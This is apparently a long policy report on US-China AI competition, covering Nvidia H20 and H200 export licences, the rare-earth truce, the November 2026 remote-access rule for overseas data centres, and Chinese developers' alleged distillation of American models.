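| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | $48.99 |

A buyer with this job has no reason to pay for Fable 5, no matter how much better it is at harder jobs. OpenAI's cheap model costs about the same as Alibaba's, so Chinese companies are not the only ones offering low prices.

Popular open models are often small enough to run on a single computer. One such model, Qwen 3.8-27B, scores 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2. An American laboratory, Thinking Machines, matched Qwen's score in November 2026 with Inkling 2 Mini. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that Americans mistake open-weight use, along with China's electricity and engineers, for progress at the frontier. It notes that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions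 in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

Wide use still matters for security. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. UK AISI therefore treats the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before anyone can run similar models without restrictions. For GLM-5.2, the gap was four to seven months.

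## The H20 and H200 sales and the rare-earth truce

Chinese developers short of computing power could make up part of the shortage by buying more Nvidia chips. Since 2025 both governments have limited how many they get, and the sales have become linked to tariffs and China's rare-earth exports.

### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025, a week after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, BIS stopped unlicensed sales of the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Huang lobbied Trump directly, and in July the administration promised to grant licences for the sales. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the ban "a negotiating chip" Washington had used in trade talks with Beijing. Lutnick tied the reversal to China's promise to resume shipping rare-earth magnets.

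The administration also wanted a share of the money, and Huang agreed to give it 15% of Nvidia's revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind BIS licensing, forbids fees for licence applications. By late August, the administration had still not written a regulation to collect the payments.

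Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, citing proposals in the US Congress to make exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied there were any. In August officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Lutnick had said on television that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and the Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders found this insulting. Nvidia had at least 1.3 million H20s destined for Chinese buyers, according to City Journal, the magazine of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. In the three months to October 2025 Nvidia sold about $50 million worth, or roughly 4,000 chips at $12,000 each.

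In December 2025, some weeks after meeting Xi, Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. This time the administration found a firmer legal basis for its share. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the chips, made in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States on their way to China so the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff.

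The January 2026 rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Sales could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Chinese buyers had to screen their own users. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of those to customers in the United States.

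### How many chips arrived

Much of the argument about these sales depends on licence counts. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the 2018 act to publish licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the totals requested and approved. The figures for the later stages in this table come from Reuters' reporting, published by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

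| Stage | Chips | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers asked to export | 3.4 million | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| BIS approved | 879,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | autumn 2026 |
| Reached large internet companies | about 10,000 each at several firms | autumn 2026 |

By May 2026 Nvidia had delivered no H200s to China, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the committee that very few had shipped (Outlook India, *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, 2026). In August China let in the first chips, for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of it had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

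The United States has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export licensing since 2020, so the 600,000 chips there had already cleared US export controls but still needed Beijing's approval.

A rough upper limit for H200 deliveries is 100,000, about a ninth of the number approved. This assumes that each of the roughly ten Chinese companies Washington had cleared to buy the chip received 10,000. Nvidia's accounts fit that estimate. It reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, equal to about 90,000 H200s at the $27,000 each that Reuters reported when sales were first being arranged. But that revenue includes other chips of the same generation, and some of the H200s may have stayed in Hong Kong. IDC's count of 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026 must be almost entirely other products.

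On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason (Mathur 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*).

### China's licences on minerals

China has responded to the chip controls by restricting exports of materials that American factories cannot easily buy elsewhere. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, and in April 2025, after Trump's tariff announcement, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets from losing strength when hot, so makers of electric motors and missiles need small amounts of them. A Chinese exporter has to tell the Commerce Ministry who will use the material and for what, and officials can take up to 45 working days to decide. Within weeks of the new requirement, Ford had to close a Chicago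 car plant for a week because it lacked magnets.

On 9 October 2025 Beijing went much further, adding five more elements to its export controls and claiming authority over foreign-made magnets and sputtering targets, the metal plates chip factories use to deposit thin films. A foreign maker would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the product's value. A $100 Japanese magnet containing ten cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium would have needed one. The ministry also said it would review case by case any use in making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below. Chinese officials had borrowed the American method of claiming authority over goods made abroad and setting a threshold based on how advanced a chip is, but they set the minimum share of value at 0.1%, while Washington usually uses 25%.

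An older Chinese measure covers other minerals. In December 2024, a day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and tightened checks on graphite. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US government estimates that China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium but mines only 36% of its antimony. China's control over antimony is therefore weaker, and Reuters found in 2025 that traders evaded the ban by shipping antimony through Thailand and Mexico. Smugglers had similarly sent chips to China through third countries.

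### A truce in two-month steps

Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff in reply to the October controls, then met Xi in Busan, South Korea, at the end of the month. The two governments agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended the October controls and the mineral ban, and the United States reduced tariffs and suspended its affiliates rule. During 2026 they extended the truce to 10 January 2027.

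The affiliates rule would extend the Entity List to firms at least half owned by listed ones. It adds the shares of several listed owners together, so it would cover a firm with two listed shareholders holding 30% and 25%, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The rule's suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) prolonged it by two months, through 10 January 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The rule will then return unless BIS acts again. BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), but the truce ends on the same date.

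China extended its own suspensions in the same way. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) covers American organisations that China had barred from receiving dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, due to return after 27 November, is now suspended until 27 January.

| Suspended measure | Announced | Suspended until | Still in force |
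|---|---|---|---|
| China's wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | 10 January 2027 | Licences for the first seven rare earths |
| China's controls on 16 American organisations | April 2025 | about 10 January 2027 | Case-by-case licences for sales to them |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony | December 2024 | 27 January 2027 | Licences, and a ban on sales for US military use |
| US affiliates rule | September 2025 | 10 January 2027 | Entity List restrictions on named firms |

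Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organisation, points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China's export-control system remains intact. The ban on sales to American military users also matters more than its place in the table suggests, because the main security argument for trading chips for these materials is that arms makers need them. The truce has helped civilian manufacturers more than arms makers.

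China extended the mineral suspension eight days after Washington announced new limits on Chinese use of rented American chips. China's Commerce Ministry said the limits broke an understanding between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, but it had taken none when the suspension was extended. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that "Trump is Xi's best option", because officials in Beijing think other parts of the administration are behind the new limits. A day after China's extension, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. The seventeen days between the two January deadlines could give Beijing a little time to respond if the wider truce collapses, while keeping the mineral ban in reserve.

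### The dispute over selling

Huang argues that if Chinese developers can buy Nvidia chips, they will keep writing software for Nvidia's platform, and Huawei will lose the customers it needs to improve. He also argues that Nvidia spends the income on research and American jobs. Kessler made the same claim for the government in January, saying that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Defenders of the sales add that the United States keeps its lead because the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips.

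City Journal, writing before Nvidia had delivered any of the newly approved H20s, argues that chips are the only important input China lacks. China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in a year, and the state-owned Bank of China pledged about $140 billion for computing centres, so the magazine expects that more American chips would quickly mean more Chinese AI. It emphasizes inference, or running finished models, because reasoning models and agents need a lot of it and also generate training data. The 1.3 million H20s would have been the largest block of inference chips in China. The article also argues that SMIC is unlikely to make enough chips for Huawei to replace Nvidia.

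The two sides disagree mainly about whether an Nvidia chip sold in China replaces a Huawei chip or adds to the total. In 2026 the Nvidia chips would mostly have added to the total, because Huawei is short of memory and already has more orders than it can fill. The 879,000 approved chips would have roughly matched Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire production for the year, measured by total processing performance. Huawei would probably still have sold every chip it made, though it might not have been able to raise prices by 60%.

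Buyers' behaviour supports Huang on one point, that Chinese developers still want his chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, worth more than $35 billion at list price. In China's unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by the end of October, three times the price a year earlier. That price also supports City Journal's claim of scarcity, though Beijing caused part of the scarcity by holding 600,000 chips in Hong Kong.

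Beijing's choices are harder to reconcile with the case for selling the chips. The technology publication The Information reported in July that officials would let companies import fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training, and wanted them to use Chinese processors to run finished models. Chinese chips are weakest at training, so American chips would fill that gap while Huawei kept the larger and easier market for running models. A US policy meant to make China dependent on Nvidia would then help China most with frontier models, while everyday AI use would be where the United States gained the least influence. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them.

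The refusal also weakens the simplest opposing argument, that chips are the only thing holding China back. If that were true, the Chinese government would be unlikely to leave 600,000 of them in storage. Based on the Institute for Progress's estimate of the computing power available to Chinese developers, those chips could have increased it by about 13%. Beijing seems to fear dependence on American suppliers more than a temporary shortage. Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips in other countries, which would limit the damage from refusing these.

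The claim about research funding is currently the weakest part of the case for selling. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, and the company forecast $130 billion for the next quarter with no data-centre sales to China. The government's 25% share would have been at most $600 million.

Critics also question who the buyers were. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and McGuire called it "astonishing" that such firms received more than 30% of the total. The list restricts Pentagon contracts but does not by itself forbid exports. Any large sale of AI chips in China will also go partly to its biggest cloud companies. Still, BIS has few ways to check how the buyers use the chips. City Journal counted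 twelve BIS export control officers abroad in 2025, two of them in China, where an agreement gives them only 180 days after a shipment to inspect it, instead of the usual five years.

### What the bargaining changed

Washington has kept some of its controls out of the negotiations. The October 2022 limits on chip factories remain, and the administration has refused Nvidia's request to sell its newer Blackwell chips. In the truce, the two governments mostly suspended new measures and kept their older controls. BIS issued the affiliates rule at the end of September 2025, China responded ten days later with new rare-earth controls, and both governments had suspended these measures by mid-November.

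The chip licences were a different kind of concession because they loosened an existing control. Washington had told its allies and courts for years that advanced chips in Chinese hands threatened American security. If so, a 15% or 25% payment does not reduce the threat. A defender can answer that governments often accept one security risk to reduce another, and that this exchange restarted magnet shipments. That defence is stronger for the H20 than for the H200, since Washington received no comparable public concession for the H200, and Beijing then refused to admit most of the H200 chips. According to the Financial Times, Chinese officials asked in 2025 for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory, which would have helped Huawei make its own chips.

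Now that both governments have traded away recent controls, each has a reason to issue another before a summit, if only to have something to give up. Washington will also find it harder to persuade the Dutch or Japanese to forgo sales, because they may wonder whether the American restriction will last. Chinese buyers face the same uncertainty, which helps Huawei's Xu sell Ascend chips on the promise of guaranteed supply. Beijing probably concluded from 2025 that mineral controls work.

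### Bills to bind the president

In 2025, Congress tried to limit the president's discretion with the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips before Nvidia could export them to China. Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, and negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill.

Three new bills have come closer to passing. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent they needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include them in this year's defence bill:

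- The AI Overwatch Act covers the sale of advanced AI chips. It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.
- The Chip Security Act would require ways to check which country an exported chip is in.
- The Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, including ASML's.

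The Overwatch Act has become stricter on its way through Congress. The version introduced in the House would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences, which Congress could then have blocked by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A president can veto such a resolution, so that version would mostly have given Congress warning. A ban in law would stop Trump from offering Blackwell chips to Xi. It would make little immediate difference to Nvidia, because the administration already refuses those sales, and it would leave the H200 to case-by-case review.

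Their chances are good. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January. The fight over Nvidia has also made it harder to oppose them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and that the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it. The White House can still press for changes before the final text appears, and Trump could veto the whole defence bill, as he did in December 2020, but Congress overrode that veto.

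If the bills fail this year, their supporters will have more votes in January. The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and all Democrats were in favour, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said Huang's return "underscores the need for Congress to act" (Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

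The Chip Security Act could give Beijing's regulators a better reason to reject American chips. In 2025 they accused Nvidia of hidden tracking, partly because of such proposals. The Match Act is probably a greater danger to the truce. China has managed with few H200s, but its plan to replace them depends on foreign chipmaking machines. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

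## Renting American chips abroad and the remote-access rule of November 2026

A Chinese developer that could not import advanced Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in a foreign data centre, send its code and data there over the internet, and download the trained weights. This appeared to be legal until November 2026.

### Why renting looked legal

Rented chips stay where they are, and BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

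In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. A Chinese company could no longer buy the chips for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence. But the National Law Review (2026) points out that the rule did not specify whether a chip was "for" a company that only rented time on it.

When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it warned that supplying chips to a cloud company that trained models for Chinese firms was a "red flag" for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Sellers had to take the warning seriously, but it did not ban commercial training. A year later, BIS told genuine data-centre operators who followed its rules that they could keep using the chips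 they had, as Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026) reports.

### The data centres that grew on the demand

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. The National Law Review attributes much of this to data centres built to serve China. Chinese developers also rented chips in Southeast Asia and West Asia from American cloud companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, according to Business Standard's *Two more Chinese AI players prepare for IPOs*, which draws on Nikkei Asia.

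According to the same article, Zhipu and MiniMax together spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) over three years, nearly half of it on rented computing power for training. The rental portion covers computing power inside China as well as abroad. MiniMax also has overseas customers to serve, since about 73% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China.

### Moonshot, Super Micro and Megaspeed

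After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a White House official accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. China's government rejected the allegations, and Moonshot had not responded to them by October, according to The Straits Times. Whether any such use was legal depends on how the chips got to Thailand and for whom. Renting them from an independent operator would probably have been lawful at the time, but having someone buy them on Moonshot's behalf without a licence would not have been. The White House has not published evidence that outsiders could check to settle the matter.

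American prosecutors have pursued several large cases over chips that physically went to China. In the best known, the Justice Department charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with helping send American-assembled servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Nvidia says it has strict compliance procedures.

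Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is suspected of smuggling but also had an open business renting out chips. 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm with state investors, set it up in 2023 as an offshore unit, according to a New York Times investigation described in Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. By November 2025, Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg, as cited in Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region (Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026)).

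American officials began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had also diverted chips to China itself. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS added the company to the Entity List 17 months later, on 23 November 2026, together with six linked firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. These were the first additions since October 2025 (The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)), so most of those 17 months coincided with Washington's truce with Beijing.

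Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls. No one has publicly proven the alleged diversion, and Singapore is examining whether the company broke Singaporean law, as Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* notes. Chris McGuire objected that the listing lacked the usual footnote extending it to foreign-made goods, which matters because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. BIS replied that selling Megaspeed any advanced AI chip was now unlawful, wherever the chip was made. The dispute makes little practical difference to Megaspeed's sites in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, because chips sent there now need a licence anyway.

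Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November because a woman who had run Megaspeed was alleged to have links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing calls the suspicion groundless, and Trump says his government has no reason to think that Huang's return endangers national security. On 1 December Huang testified for nearly 12 hours to leaders of two House committees and said that Nvidia complied with export law. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips were diverted to China, which he used to deny, but had not said that the chips were Nvidia's (WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026)).

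### What the rule requires

BIS released the remote-access rule four days after Huang resigned, and it took effect on 19 November. The bureau's announcement said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS (2026)). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the controversy over Huang drove the rule. The controversy probably explains the rule's timing better than the idea behind it, since the House had passed a bill against remote access in January (VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*).

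Under the main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate TPP" to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of the chips those companies can use. Several sites count as one data centre if their operator links them to share work as a single whole.

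BIS judges a customer by its ultimate parent, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The licence requirement also applies when a customer from another country uses the chips to train or supply models for a covered company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. A supplier must now obtain the data centre's records of its customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

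The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If an operator starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. Operators that already provided such access when BIS published the rule have 90 days to get one, and BIS guidance of 1 December gives the deadline as 17 February 2027, VOA reports. Those that miss it "face future export restrictions", according to the rule's text as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A growing data-centre company that cannot buy the next generation of chips would soon lose customers, so the threat is serious even if BIS never fines anyone.

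A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. BIS says these countries present a higher risk of diversion. Recipients with an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month on what it sent them. This gives Microsoft or Amazon an advantage over a Malaysian competitor, which has to wait for a licence. But the limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to American-owned data centres abroad.

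BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products or videos for each user. The data centre may provide computing power above the limit to a Chinese company if the company uses it only for such systems and the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. A Chinese shopping site could therefore rent thousands of chips to choose which products to show, but its provider would need a licence before the site could use them to write product descriptions.

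### How much computing the limit allows

The H100's exact total processing performance is 15,832, so 757 H100s stay just under the limit and 758 exceed it. The National Law Review calculates that it takes only 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 of its B300s to exceed the limit.

| | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the November 2026 rule | 12 million | 1 |
| Yearly licence-free allowance per customer in the Diffusion Rule | 26.9 million | 2.2 |
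| Cluster of 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek V3 | about 32.4 million | 2.7 |
| Cluster of 100,000 H100s | about 1.6 billion | 132 |

Under this rule, DeepSeek could not have rented its V3 cluster abroad unless the provider got a licence. It could still have trained the model on 757 chips, but the final run would have taken about 153 days instead of 57.

A larger training run, of 10²⁶ operations, takes about 35 days on 100,000 H100s and would take more than 12 years on 757. Under the limit, renters can therefore still run experiments, adapt existing models and slowly train a model of V3's size, but they cannot rent enough chips at a single site to train a new frontier model unless BIS grants a licence.

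### Whether the rental was already illegal

BIS says part of the rule was already in force, because the October 2023 requirement covered exports to a foreign data centre if a Chinese company was the centre's "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute)" remote user. It says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves.

There is a reasonable argument for that reading. If a cloud company builds and fills a data centre for one Chinese tenant, the data centre is "for" that tenant in the ordinary sense, whoever owns the chips. Nvidia seems to have applied a similar standard before the rule came out. According to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* (2026), Nvidia had cut off about half of its Asian buyers and told data-centre operators that more than half of their business must come from non-Chinese companies.

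Most of the published legal commentary is more doubtful. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" remote access. WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to regulate such services. The House passed the bill in January, but it has not become law. The 2025 warning is also awkward for BIS, because it described training for Chinese companies on rented chips as a red flag without mentioning that a licence might already be necessary.

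The doubt about BIS's authority affects the new rule too. BIS has firm authority to attach conditions to a chip that a supplier has yet to ship, but weaker authority to require a foreign operator to get permission for a service it sells using chips it bought lawfully years ago. Wilmer's lawyers could not identify which existing prohibition the licences due by 17 February would lift. A vote in Congress would settle the question. Without one, a data-centre company that challenged BIS would risk losing its supply of American chips. That risk may be why the rule works even if part of it is legally weak.

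### Early effects on Zhipu and Moonshot

Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that American companies' measures against distillation, or training on the outputs of their models, had already delayed the model (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). The new rule had been in force for only a week, so it cannot explain that delay, but the same person expected the rule to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

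Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model every six months since July 2025. The company expects that losing all its overseas access would stretch that interval to 12 months or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Capacity in China could not make up the difference, according to Reuters' source.

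Moonshot has looked for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Moving to Europe would not avoid the rule, which applies to data centres there as it does in Malaysia. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told partners to stop delivering servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Moonshot has reportedly given up a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, relays both reports without confirmation from either company.

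All these forecasts rest on unnamed sources and assume that BIS will refuse most licences. BIS says it will decide case by case, and it has not had time to build a record of decisions. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the limits matter most for pretraining, the long first stage that builds a model's basic abilities. Developers could keep improving existing models for some months, so the effect on China's lag may not show until the flagship models due in 2027 are late or weak.

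The loss would be smaller for China as a whole than for Moonshot. The Institute for Progress had forecast that foreign clouds would provide nearly a third of Chinese developers' computing power in 2027. Without them, the total would equal about six million H100s, which would still be 30% growth. Developers with their own Nvidia chips would then gain on those that rent.

### Beijing and the host countries

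China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, and urged Washington to return to talks (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* (2026)). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused the United States of interfering in China's trade with other countries. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* also quotes Chen Hong, a professor in Shanghai, who blames domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles" in Washington. Doshi, from the opposite side, gives a similar account of the timing.

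Beijing had made foreign data centres more important by holding up H200 imports. The rule closes a route that suited both Chinese developers, who could use American chips, and Chinese officials, who could keep those chips out of the home market.

Southeast Asian governments have more to lose than Washington does, since the data centres bring them investment. Their public response so far has been to tighten their own checks. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports, and both Malaysia and Singapore have increased their scrutiny of shipments. They have a strong incentive to cooperate, because the Commerce Department says in the rule that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or Entity List designations.

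### What the rule does not reach

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. It therefore lets a Chinese company rent any number of H100s in Virginia, but not 758 in Malaysia unless the provider has a licence. The difference makes some sense, because American authorities can inspect an operator on their own territory and order it to cut off a customer. Even so, the gap is an obvious target for the next bill in Congress.

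The rule also does not cover chips already in China, chips too weak to be on the control list, or Chinese-made chips. It does not stop Chinese companies from renting below the limit, which is enough for much everyday use.

One argument for restricting the rental trade less is that it gave Washington leverage over Chinese developers, which it loses if they move to Huawei. An operator can end a rental in a day, whereas a chip sold to China works there for years. The counterargument is that two months of rental is long enough to train a model, and nobody can take the weights back afterwards. Senators of both parties seem to have accepted the counterargument. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, told Huang at a hearing on 3 December that remote use of American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand "cannot be tolerated" (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's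 Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The remote-access rule will be harder to enforce than controls on chip shipments, because an inspector can count the servers in a building, but only the operator's records show who used them.

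## Distillation: copying a model through its outputs

A Chinese developer can benefit from American computing power without buying or renting a chip, by asking an American model questions and training its own model on the answers. American officials call this distillation. During 2026 they and Anthropic accused eight Chinese developers of doing it on a very large scale, and many analysts now think it is one of the main reasons China is not further behind.

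### From probabilities to written answers

Distillation began as a way for companies to shrink their own models. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then at Google, trained a small "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a large "teacher". An image classifier gives each possible label a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(label) = e^(z/T) ÷ the sum of e^(z/T) over all labels

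T, the temperature, is normally 1. Suppose the teacher scores a photograph of a cat 5 for "cat", 2 for "fox" and 0 for "lorry". At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are about 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%, so the student learns little beyond the correct label. At a temperature of 3 they are about 64%, 24% and 12%, so the student also learns that a cat looks more like a fox than like a lorry. Each example then carries more information, so the student needs fewer examples. Google, OpenAI and Amazon all sell distillation as a service, according to Quanta Magazine.

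A language model also calculates a probability for each possible next token, but outside customers usually see little more than the finished text. A competitor therefore trains its model on that text, as it would on text by a skilled person. Epoch AI, in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), considers the word "distillation" inaccurate for this. The text shows which token the teacher chose but not how probable the alternatives were.

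Written reasoning makes up for some of that loss because it shows the student the steps to an answer. The answer alone teaches it almost nothing about the next problem. The teacher can also mark the student's own attempts. Alibaba reported that its Qwen3 models scored 74.4% on a mathematics competition with this kind of feedback, compared with 55.0% after training on ready-made answers, and that the method took about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning would have needed.

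### What the student gains and what it misses

Copying saves the most compute in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model works through tasks by trial and error. American companies now use more than half of their compute on such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A model that solves a hard problem once in 200 attempts needs about 200 attempts to produce one usable example, while a student model can get one from a single solution by its teacher.

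DeepSeek published small models that it had trained on R1's answers, and their scores show how much a student loses as it shrinks. Epoch AI compares them with R1 on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions:

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
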